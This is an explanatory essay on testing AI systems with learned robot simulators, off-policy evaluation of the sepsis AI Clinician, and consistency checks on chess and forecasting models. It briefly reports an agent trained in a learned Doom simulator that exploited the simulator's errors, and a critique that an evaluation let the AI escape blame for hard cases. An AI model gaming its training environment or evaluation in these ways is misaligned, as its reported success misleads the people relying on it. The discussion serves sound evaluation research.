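Veo's predictions were too low, but Wang, Syed and colleagues found that policies scored slightly higher in their simulator than in reality on three of the four tasks. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise reports that two learned simulators made tasks easier. Testers therefore can't apply one correction to the success rates of all learned simulators. They have to measure each simulator's error against real trials, and that error may change when the policies do.

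Some recent papers report even higher correlations. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' results in 4,188 simulated rollouts and their standing in RoboArena, a ranking based on real-world tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, with a rank violation of only 0.002. In the second paper's test, however, the video model received actions the policies had chosen, and the policies never reacted to the generated images. This is a useful check of a video model, but it can't replace real trials if the actions have to come from those trials.

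Jain and colleagues got much worse results with Ctrl-World, a video model that anyone can download. Its rank violation was 0.23, and its clips often contained invented details when the robot touched an object, which made them hard to score. They concluded that the open video models of the time were not reliable enough for varied scenes.

Their own simulator keeps a conventional physics engine and uses learned methods to copy the look and shape of a real place from a few minutes of video. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. Across six scenes, the average correlation with real results was 0.83, so LIBERO's weakness is not inherent to physics engines. To get this result, the researchers first had to train every policy briefly on simulated demonstrations to adapt it to the simulator's images, so the policy in the simulator was not quite the same as the one on the real robot.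 Physics engines also still have difficulty with soft objects and complicated contacts. A video model has an advantage there because nobody has to specify how a rope bends.

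## Do learned simulators fail where robots fail?

A simulator can predict a robot's success rate correctly and still predict the wrong kinds of failure. Suppose a policy drops the cup in four out of ten real runs, but reaches for the wrong cup in four out of ten simulated runs. Both success rates are 60%, but a developer who trusted the simulator would work on the robot's choice of objects when the problem is its grip. Most of the robot-arm studies compared only success rates, which cannot reveal this mismatch.

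In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a policy fails in a learned simulator for the same reason, at the same stage of the task, and after the same change to the scene as in a reference environment.

### Same score, different failures

The reference results came from 6,900 rollouts, 50 for each combination of policy and task. Of these, 5,000 ran in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, and 1,500 in LIBERO. The other 400 used a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. RoboTwin and LIBERO are hand-built, so most of the study compares learned simulators with hand-built ones. Using a simulator as the reference let the researchers rerun it from the same starts and see how much its results varied by chance, but those results don't show what a real robot would do.

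The tests covered seven learned simulators on RoboTwin and six of them on the other two platforms. Each simulated rollout began with the opening image and robot position of a reference rollout, and the policy then responded to generated images. Experts sorted the failures into planning failures, such as closing a cabinet before putting the object inside, and execution failures, such as missing a grasp. They also recorded the stage at which the decisive error occurred.

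For each policy and task, the researchers compared how often each type of failure occurred. If execution failures made up 40% of the reference rollouts and 20% of the simulated ones, the error was 20 points. They also calculated, task by task, how well each simulator reproduced the differences between five policies. These are the RoboTwin results:

| Simulator | Average error in how often a failure type occurs | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failures at each stage |
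|---|---|---|---|
| DW05 | 15.9 points | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Ctrl-World | 17.1 points | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 18.4 points | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| A2World | 21.1 points | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| DreamDojo | 22.4 points | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| BWM | 23.6 points | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 33.5 points | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| RoboTwin, run again | 6.1 points | 0.94 | 0.90 |

DW05 tracked success rates best, but its results were almost useless for identifying the stage where each policy tends to fail. In one task, the robot had to arrange three blocks by size. One policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the reference rollouts and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%.

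Even the success-rate correlations are much lower than most in the robot-arm studies. Repeated RoboTwin runs gave closely matching results, so chance does not explain the difference. Other researchers usually average each policy's results over many tasks before comparing, which lets errors on individual tasks cancel out.

To find where the policy starts to fail, Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. On each hand-built platform, they kept 60 pairs of neighbouring scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then measured every pair again with new rollouts, because some of the differences could have been due to chance.

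RoboTwin provided 420 comparisons, from seven simulators and 60 pairs. The learned simulators understated the change in 400 of them, or 95.2%. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four simulators predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

The 95.2% figure is weaker evidence against the simulators than it looks. The researchers had picked pairs with sharp changes, so even a simulator that produced success rates at random would usually understate them. They also didn't test pairs where the reference stayed the same, so the figure doesn't show how often the simulators produce a sharp change when the reference has none. Whether the simulators get the direction of the change right is a fairer test. The best simulator for each kind of change scored 68.5% for position,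 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. A second run of RoboTwin scored 95% to 100%.

In LIBERO the errors in failure types were larger, from 27.1 to 38.1 points, and some simulators produced far too many failures. One task began with picking up a can of soup. The three policies failed at this step in 18%, 36% and 26% of the reference rollouts, but in 98% to 100% of DreamDojo's. If nearly every simulated rollout fails, testers cannot see where a policy starts to have trouble. The LIBERO simulators predicted the direction of a change correctly at most 17.5% of the time, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

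On the real G1, four policies were tested on each of two tasks, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and putting clothes in a basket. They succeeded between 28% and 78% of the time. The average error in failure types ranged from 9.2 points for GE-Sim 2.0 to 23.6 for Cosmos-Predict-2.5. These errors are smaller than on the simulated platforms, and some of the 9.2 points may be chance, since two sets of RoboTwin rollouts differed by 6.1. But two tasks are too few to conclude that learned simulators match reality better than they match RoboTwin. A2World reproduced some of the differences between policies in the sweeping task, with correlations of 0.51 for failure types and 0.47 for stages. In the clothes task, the correlations were −0.21 and 0.05. The researchers did not test the edge of failure on the real robot.

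Zhang and colleagues further trained all the simulators on expert demonstrations, which contain few failures, so the results may reflect the training data as much as the models.

### Missed grasps that end in success

In recordings of skilled robots, an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes around it and lifts. A model trained on such recordings can learn to make the object rise whether or not the gripper is holding it. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a test in which the robot should have failed to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed it succeeding, with nothing visibly wrong. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that four publicly released models similarly predicted success for actions that had failed.

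In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this without recording new failures. They altered recorded movements so that the gripper ended up in a different place, and had their simulator generate what would follow. Nobody knew what would really have happened, but people could spot impossible results, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. The researchers collected labels for 44,900 generated videos and used them to train and test a second model that recognizes such errors. They then trained the simulator further, using the second model's scores as the reward. In 160 test cases with altered movements, the number of videos with an impossible interaction fell from 77 to 10.

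They also fed 240 action sequences from four policies into the learned simulator and compared the outcomes with RoboTwin's. The average error in success rates was 7.08 points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline model. Each rate came from about ten sequences, so a single run changes it by about 10 points, and both errors are roughly that size. RoboTwin is again a hand-built simulator, and the policies did not react to the generated images.

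A simulator can also get the outcome wrong without showing anything impossible, because a cup tipping over and a cup staying upright can look equally natural on video. GE-Sim 2.0 had impossible interactions in only 7.5% of the same 160 cases, but in Zhang's RoboTwin test its frequencies of failure types were off by 18.4 points. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the tests used different robots and training data.

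A hand-built simulator can supply the missing failures. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, replayed successful grasps in one with the robot's hand shifted off target, and kept the runs in which the object was not lifted. Simulated failures made up a tenth of the data they used to adapt the model to the real robot and its tasks. The researchers then compared simulated and real success rates for three policies on four tasks. The failure data raised the correlation from 0.93 to 0.95, which is a negligible difference with only 12 points. The fitted lines, in percentages, are more informative:

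without failure data: simulated rate = 0.76 × real rate + 18.41

with failure data: simulated rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.53

According to these lines, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 18% of the time in the first simulator and 11% in the second, so false successes became less common but did not disappear. A policy that always succeeds would appear to succeed about 94% of the time in the first and 93% in the second. If the lines hold that far, both simulators show false failures in roughly 6% or 7% of a perfect policy's rollouts, and the extra training did not reduce them.

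The kind of failure in the training data seems to matter too. The method in *World Models Dream of Success* alters successful movements, checks in a simulator or on a real robot whether they now fail, and trains on the results. On a real arm, 90% of the predictions for failed actions resembled successes after training on successful demonstrations alone, compared with 33% after training with the altered movements. The same number of failures from ordinary runs of a policy helped the model much less in telling success from failure. Seeing two nearly identical movements, only one of which works, probably makes it easier for the model to learn which detail decides the outcome.

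*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses scoring to account for the remaining errors. Objects in its simulator sometimes fall apart or change shape when the robot touches them, and a yes-or-no verdict would count these as policy failures. Instead, GPT-4o scores each rollout from 0 to 5. A success earns 5, a simulation breakdown on contact with the right object earns 3, and a breakdown during the approach earns 1. Across eight policies, the rank correlation with RoboArena was 0.922 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.970 with the finer scale.

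The ordinary correlation was 0.989, the same as in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, which appears to describe the same experiment. The 4,186 rollouts took about 100 hours of processor time. At the pace of OpenVLA's real trials, the same number would take 167 hours of human work.

Partial credit makes the ranking fairer, but it cannot recover an outcome the simulator failed to produce, such as whether the robot would have dropped a simulated cup that dissolved on contact. In about 100 rollouts, the judge also scored roughly one point higher than people did, and it sometimes reported success when almost nothing in the scene had changed.

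### A thousand false alarms for one real failure

The policies in these studies fail often, so many of the failures that appear in a simulator are likely to be real. If a policy is very reliable, most of its simulated failures may be false alarms.

Suppose a robot fails once in a million rollouts. The simulator reproduces that failure, but it also produces a false failure once in every thousand rollouts. A million simulated rollouts then contain one real failure and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one in a thousand of the failures found is real. If the robot failed in one rollout out of five, more than 99% of the failures found in the same simulator would be real.

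Even a simulator with this many false alarms could save a lot of work. At 2.4 minutes per rollout, testers could retry 1,000 reported failures on a real robot in 40 hours, while a million real rollouts would take more than four and a half years. But if the robot fails only half the time in a given situation, a single retest has a 50% chance of missing the failure. Retesting every case five times would reduce that chance to about 3% and take 200 hours.

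This calculation assumes that testers pick the simulated situations at random. A search like that of Uesato and colleagues instead picks the situations with the highest predicted risk. In a learned simulator, the scene with the highest predicted risk may be one that the simulator gets wrong. Suppose the robot drops a wet glass in 30% of attempts, both in reality and in the simulator. It handles a spoon perfectly in reality, but the spoon vanishes in 90% of simulated attempts. The search will pick the spoon. The more scenes it compares, the more likely it is to find an extreme error of this kind. Go researchers don't have this problem, because a simulated game of Go is a real game.

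Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, ran into the same difficulty while training an agent to succeed. They built a learned simulator of a scene from the video game Doom and trained the agent entirely inside it. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, the agent learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which is impossible in the real game. The conference version of their paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes policies that got a perfect score in the simulator most of the time but did worse than random play in the real game. Training rewarded whatever worked in the simulator, which led the agent into situations unlike the simulator's training data, where its predictions were wrong.

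Ha and Schmidhuber partly addressed this by making the simulator more random, so that a trick relying on one precise error would no longer work reliably. This also made the simulator less realistic. In a failure search, averaging several models may help in a similar way, because they are less likely to share a mistake. Xu and colleagues averaged ten models and also ran every test they chose in the original environment, so a wrong prediction wasted one test but never counted as a failure.

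As on the car test track, retesting reported failures exposes false alarms but never missed failures. If the simulator's video shows a successful lift where the real robot would have missed the grasp, the rollout counts as a pass and nobody looks at it again. False passes are therefore worse for a failure search than false alarms, which only waste time. To learn how many passes are wrong, testers have to try a random sample of them on the real robot. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 real rollouts without a failure, as many as testers would need without a simulator.

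### What a hundred paired trials can correct

Testers who want to estimate a failure rate can correct for a simulator's errors without knowing where they occur. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated rollouts with a small number of paired trials:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result)

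Suppose 6% of 10,000 simulated rollouts fail. In 100 paired trials, the real robot fails 11 times and the simulated robot fails 7 times. The simulator underestimated the failure rate in these pairs by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 4% = 10%. The correction accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, provided the testers choose the pairs at random and not from the reported failures.

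How much real testing this saves depends on how often the two results agree. With n paired trials and N further simulated rollouts, the variance of the estimate is:

(variance of the real-minus-simulated difference) / n + (variance of the simulated results) / N

Take a failure rate of 10% in both reality and the simulator, and a correlation of 0.8 between paired results. A yes-or-no result with a 10% failure rate has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variance of the difference is:

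0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.036

With 100 pairs and 10,000 further simulated rollouts, the variance of the estimate is:

0.036/100 + 0.09/10,000 = 0.000369

With real trials alone, the variance would be 0.09 divided by the number of trials, so matching a variance of 0.000369 would take 0.09/0.000369, or about 244 trials. Running more simulations would barely help, since even an unlimited number would make the 100 pairs only as precise as 250 real trials.

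A correlation of 0.8 also requires close agreement. In 100 pairs, the robot and the simulated robot would fail together about eight times, and each would fail alone only about twice. The high correlations in the robot-arm studies don't show that simulators agree this closely with real robots, because they compare the average scores of different policies, not individual runs. A real robot can also succeed on one run and fail on another from the same start, so even a very good simulator will sometimes disagree with a single real trial.

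Badithela and colleagues tried the method with a hand-built simulator and a real robot arm that had to pick up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored partial as well as complete success. For one policy, the correlation was about 0.7 and the method saved just over 25% of the real trials. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. Based on the variances alone, the method should have saved nearly half the trials for the first policy. Much of the difference is probably due to the researchers' use of confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. The 244 trials calculated above are therefore a best case.

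They also tested the second policy from easier starting positions only, where its real score averaged 98.3%. The correlation dropped to about −0.05, and the correction had a higher variance (0.029) than the real results (0.014). By that measure, 60 paired trials were worth only about 29 ordinary real trials, so the testers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

The problem is much worse when failures are very rare. In the earlier example, the robot fails once in a million rollouts and the simulator invents failures once in a thousand, so ten thousand simulated rollouts contain about ten failures, a rate of 0.1%. About 90% of the time, 100 paired trials will contain no failures of either kind. The correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at 0.1%, a thousand times too high. Most of the rest of the time, the pairs will include one false alarm. The correction is then −1 percentage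 point and the estimate is −0.9%, which is impossible. The estimates would be right on average over many repetitions of the test, but no single estimate would be useful.

Even a much better simulator would make little difference. If it had the right failure rate and kept a correlation of 0.8, each paired trial would provide at most as much information as 2.5 real trials. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a million rollouts takes about three million real trials without a failure. The simulator would reduce this to 1.2 million paired trials at best, which would take one robot more than five years of continuous work at OpenVLA's pace.

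## Sepsis treatment: judging a policy from past records

Testers can compare a robot's grasp in a simulator with the same grasp on a real table, but a hospital patient gets only one course of treatment. If the patient dies, nobody can return to the first evening to test whether a different dose would have helped. Testers can still use the stored record to query a medical AI about what treatment it would have recommended that evening, which takes only a moment of computing.

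Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to organ failure. To keep blood flowing to the organs, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about the right balance between the two. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a program to choose the doses and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018).

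The researchers developed the AI Clinician using 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital, and held back a fifth of them for testing. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 patient states according to 48 measurements. They also divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 combinations. By counting what happened after each combination in each state, they built a table of probabilities that acts as a simple learned simulator of patients. An algorithm then found the combination with the best average result in each state, where survival for 90 days scored 100 and death scored −100.

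The researchers tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. The doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time.

If the score of 84.5 were accurate, fewer than 9% of these patients would have died, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. Halving sepsis deaths would be an extraordinary advance, and the researchers noted that attempts to develop new treatments had failed for more than a decade. No patient had yet been treated on the system's advice. Wighton nevertheless wrote in Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system had been found to predict the best treatment strategy.

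### Looking for patients who match

The estimate came from off-policy evaluation, which uses the results of one policy's decisions to judge another policy. The idea is to find past patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have advised, and see how they fared. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the usual weight for a patient's record:

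w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T)

Here s is the patient's state at each of T decisions, a is the treatment the doctor gave, π is the probability that the AI would choose that treatment, and μ is the probability that doctors would choose it. The estimated value of the AI's policy is the average of all patients' outcomes, each multiplied by that patient's weight. This is importance sampling again, except that the test cases come from treatments doctors chose years earlier for reasons unrelated to testing an AI.

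If the AI always gives a single recommendation, π is 1 when the doctor's treatment matches it and 0 otherwise. One mismatch therefore removes the whole record. Suppose doctors agree with the policy half the time, independently at each of ten decisions. The chance of a complete match is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 17 of 17,000 records remain. Each gets a weight of 1,024 to stand in for the records that were removed.

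| Agreement at each decision | Records that match on all ten | Matches among 17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 5,900 |
| 75% | 5.6% | 960 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 17 |
| 25% | 0.0001% | 0.02 |

If three of the 17 patients died, the true death rate could be from about 4% to 43%. If none of them suffered a particular injury, the policy could still cause it in 16% of patients.

In real records, a policy's agreement with doctors on one decision is not independent of its agreement on the next, but the test still loses nearly all the patients. Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar policy on the same Boston hospital's database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients' records lasted 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, so the test relied mostly on people with unusually short stays. Even a policy that always chose the doctors'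 most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues used two standard remedies. They assumed that the AI would follow its recommendation only 99% of the time, which keeps every record in the calculation. But if the other 1% is spread evenly over the 24 alternatives, one mismatch still makes a record count about 2,400 times less. They also divided by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate much steadier but introduces a bias. If a single record has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that patient's outcome.

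The result also depended on how the researchers modelled the doctors' behaviour. When they tried 500 versions of that model, the AI's lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit in only 66.4% of those versions.

### Unusual advice has the fewest records

Suppose that one of the ten recommendations is a treatment doctors choose once in a hundred similar cases, while they still agree with the other nine half the time. The expected number of matching records is then:

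17,000 × (1/2)⁹ × 1/100 ≈ 0.33

The records most likely contain no matching patient. If they contain one, the estimate depends entirely on whether that patient survived. But a policy can be much better than doctors only if it sometimes makes decisions they would not, and those are also the decisions where it could make a mistake no doctor would make. Researchers can test an unusual Go move by playing it out a thousand times, but they have almost no past cases for checking unusual medical advice.

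The AI Clinician's designers dealt with this partly by restricting its choices, excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training records. This makes wild recommendations less likely, but it also keeps the program from discovering a treatment that doctors have never tried. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the team's later reply to critics, reports that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. But 5% is still low for this kind of test, since two such choices in a row would match only one record in 400.

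### What the doctor saw and the database did not

More records would solve the problem of small numbers, but not that of hidden causes. A doctor may give a stronger treatment because a patient looks grey and confused, which the database may not record. In the following invented example, a high dose reduces every patient's risk of death by a quarter. Half of the 200 patients look ill and half look well, but their recorded measurements are identical.

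| Patients | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who look ill | 80 patients, 30% die | 20 patients, 40% die |
| 100 who look well | 20 patients, 7.5% die | 80 patients, 10% die |
| All 200 | 25.5% die | 16% die |

In the combined records, the helpful dose appears to increase deaths. Reweighting cannot correct this error, because the weights depend only on recorded information, which does not distinguish the two kinds of patient. Even with a million patients, the calculation would still favour the low dose.

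A real disagreement of this kind concerns corticosteroids, which suppress inflammation. Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *EHR-MPC* that a policy learned from hospital records suggested using them less than doctors do, whereas randomized trials indicate that they probably reduce deaths. Hidden causes could explain the conflict, but the patients and doses may also have differed.

### Criticism and reply

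Gottesman and colleagues published their warnings several months before the AI Clinician paper, and Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both. The group had noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so the records contain bad results for aggressive treatment and almost no results for minimal treatment. An algorithm can then rate minimal treatment higher because the records contain little evidence against it.

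One of their estimation methods even ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others they tested. The only patients who matched it had received neither, and most of those were not very ill. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found the same warning sign in the AI Clinician paper, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They argued that the test also let the AI avoid difficult cases, because a patient's death counted fully against the doctors but hardly at all against the AI if it had disagreed with their treatment.

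Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug result came from comparing the healthiest patients with everyone else. They argued that the AI's score could not have the same cause, because the AI recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This answers the narrow charge that the AI scored well by leaving patients untreated. But their explanation also implies that the method can give a bad policy a high score by changing which patients it counts, and other kinds of selection could still favour the AI.

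The original paper's second argument was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the AI's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown how weak such evidence can be. They drew the same graph for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and both times patients appeared to do best when their treatment matched the policy. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so any policy that usually recommends a low dose will look good on this graph.

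Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the program. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for a long stretch between hours 20 and 35, although the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target for much of that time. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one example proves little. Both objections are fair, but a failure in a re-creation is a reason to test the original program on the same case, which takes one query.

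Another criticism of the original design is that it summarizes data over four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, trigger treatment and recover within that time. The summary may then show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, so a program could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

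They also reported that their table of probabilities closely matched reality. In 2.5 million simulated courses of treatment, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the records. But the simulated patients received the treatments that doctors usually give, for which the table had the most data. The check therefore gives little evidence of what would happen if treatment followed the AI's advice. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the system was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients.

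Researchers still use off-policy evaluation for newer systems, including language models. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) does so with 500 test patients from the Boston database. The study combines two estimators that tend to fail in different ways and treats results as more reliable when the two agree. This helps with statistical noise, but Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that agreement does not remove assumptions the estimators share. If the records omit the reason for a treatment, both can be wrong in the same direction.

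### Simulated patients and real doctors

A simulated patient can receive every treatment in turn from the same starting point. Pickard and colleagues built such a "digital twin" from the records of eight hospitals. They used the same kind of model that predicts the next word in a text, but theirs predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a blood test or a dose. To try a treatment, the program adds it to the record and generates what might follow. A planner compares several treatments this way, chooses the one with the best predicted outcome, and repeats the process when new measurements arrive.

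This planner did better than earlier methods in simulation, but only about as well as they did when Pickard and colleagues judged it by reweighting real records. A simulated patient learned from data can be biased by hidden causes in that data, in addition to having the errors of any learned simulator. Testers also can't check it with paired trials as they would a simulated robot, because for each real patient they see only the result of the treatment that was given. By searching millions of simulated patients, testers might find possibly dangerous recommendations for doctors to review, but they could not establish how many of them would cause harm.

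Queries can find some suspicious recommendations without simulating patients. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to somebody with very low blood pressure, and checked the AI Clinician's recommendations at 984,269 points in patients' records. It chose a hazardous option 20,079 times, compared with 21,489 for the doctors. Retraining it with penalties for these choices reduced the AI's total to 18,929. Such a search takes little effort, but it covers only dangers that somebody thought to define. Some of the choices it flags may also have been reasonable. Doctors left very low blood pressure essentially untreated in more than half of the relevant cases, and they may sometimes have had good reasons that the records omit.

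The same study shows that value estimates can be very unreliable. The estimate was 99.5 for the original AI policy and 0 for the doctors. If the study used the 2018 paper's scale, these estimates imply that almost every patient would survive under the AI and half would die under the doctors, which is not believable.

Doctors can also act as a safeguard by rejecting bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this with 38 intensive-care physicians, using a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are counted. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones. The researchers wrote all the advice themselves and made the unsafe doses extreme, so the study doesn't show how often an AI makes such errors or whether doctors would notice subtler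 ones.

Rejections would not be a good way to find rare errors either. If one recommendation in 1,000 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in this study, only about one in 350 of the recommendations they rejected would be unsafe.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, looked at difficult cases. Across the records of 6,928 patients, their AI's policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. But this advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and among those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely, the cases where doctors would most want help.

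They then gave 228 American physicians written descriptions of complex cases, for which a panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Without AI advice, the physicians chose a treatment the panel considered optimal 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the AI, they did so 56.3% of the time, although the difference could be due to chance. Following the AI's recommendation every time would have led to an optimal choice in only 31.8% of cases, so the physicians corrected much of its bad advice. No patient received any of these treatments, and if the AI had found a better treatment than the experts knew of, the panel's ratings would have counted it as a mistake.

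### What a randomized trial can detect

Randomly assigning patients to treatments solves the problem of hidden causes because it makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. But a randomized trial still cannot show what would have happened to an individual patient under the other treatment.

Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial of less fluid and earlier vasopressors, a strategy resembling the AI Clinician's average advice. Enrolling 1,000 patients at 51 sites took four years. The median patient in each group spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. This result weakens the case for a general shift towards vasopressors. It doesn't refute the AI Clinician, which was meant to adjust doses to each patient, because the trial used no AI and tested a fixed strategy in emergency departments.

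Trials of AI advice are beginning. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* is a registered randomized trial of advice from ChatGPT-5 for critically ill patients, including people with sepsis. Such a trial can show whether the advice helps or harms patients on average. Rare fatal errors are much harder to detect, because many patients with sepsis die even with good treatment, and a death caused by bad advice may look like any other.

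Suppose 20% of patients die under ordinary care, and an AI's mistakes kill one more in every 1,000. With 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of patients needed in each group is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.201 × 0.799) / 0.001² ≈ 2 million

At the pace of Peake's trial, enrolling both groups would take about 16,000 years.

Detecting harms that doctors can recognize in an individual patient takes far fewer people. Peake and colleagues found fluid in the lungs of 5.0% of patients in the higher-fluid group and 0.6% in the vasopressor group, a clear difference even with fewer than 500 patients in each. But an injury that never appeared among the 481 patients in the vasopressor group could still affect about one patient in 160.

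## Forecasts: the model can be asked again, the event cannot be rerun

If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been good. Testers can't rerun the election to check, but they can ask the model as many related questions as they like.

### Looking for contradictions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed asking a model groups of related questions whose correct answers must fit together. A team has to survive the group stage to win a tournament, so a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving that stage. If the model's second answer is 40%, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Testers can't tell which, but they can detect the error by logic alone, without knowing the tournament's outcome.

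One of their tests used Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings of each one under seven rotations and reflections. The ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. When two ratings of the same position differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the difference, which is more than 0.25 in those 180 positions.

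Searching eight times as deeply reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also wrote a program that gradually altered positions to make the contradictions larger. The program raised the share of differences above 0.5 from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%, with Leela searching more deeply than in the first test. A program like this finds misjudged positions, many of which would never arise in play, whereas the Go attack produced a way to win.

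Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, two OpenAI language models that newer ones have since surpassed. For each of 175 questions about future events, they asked separately for the probability that the event would happen and the probability that it would not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of GPT-4's pairs and 52.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

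A harder check used Bayes' rule, which relates the chances of two events A and B:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

Both sides equal the chance that A and B both happen. GPT-4 failed on 30 of 51 groups of questions (58.8%) and GPT-3.5-turbo on 35 (68.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing these rates with the 10.9% makes them look worse than they are, because the researchers took the square root of the mismatch before applying their limit of 0.2, so a mismatch of four percentage points was enough to fail.

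Instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together cut its failures on opposite questions from 10.9% to 2.9%, but it did no better on reworded questions or on Bayes' rule. Reducing one kind of contradiction evidently did not give the model a more coherent picture of the future.

### Does inconsistency predict error?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by how much money somebody could make from them. If a bookmaker's odds contradict each other, a gambler can combine bets so as to profit whatever happens. For a forecaster that gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit under their betting rules is:

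V = −2 × ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

V is 0.010 when a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, and 0.057 when the answers are 89% and 1%. Each pair's sum is ten points away from 100%, but by this measure the second is more than five times as serious. If the event really has an 89% chance, its opposite has an 11% chance, eleven times what the forecaster said.

The researchers applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models. They used questions whose answers had become known in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, so they could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores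 0.25.

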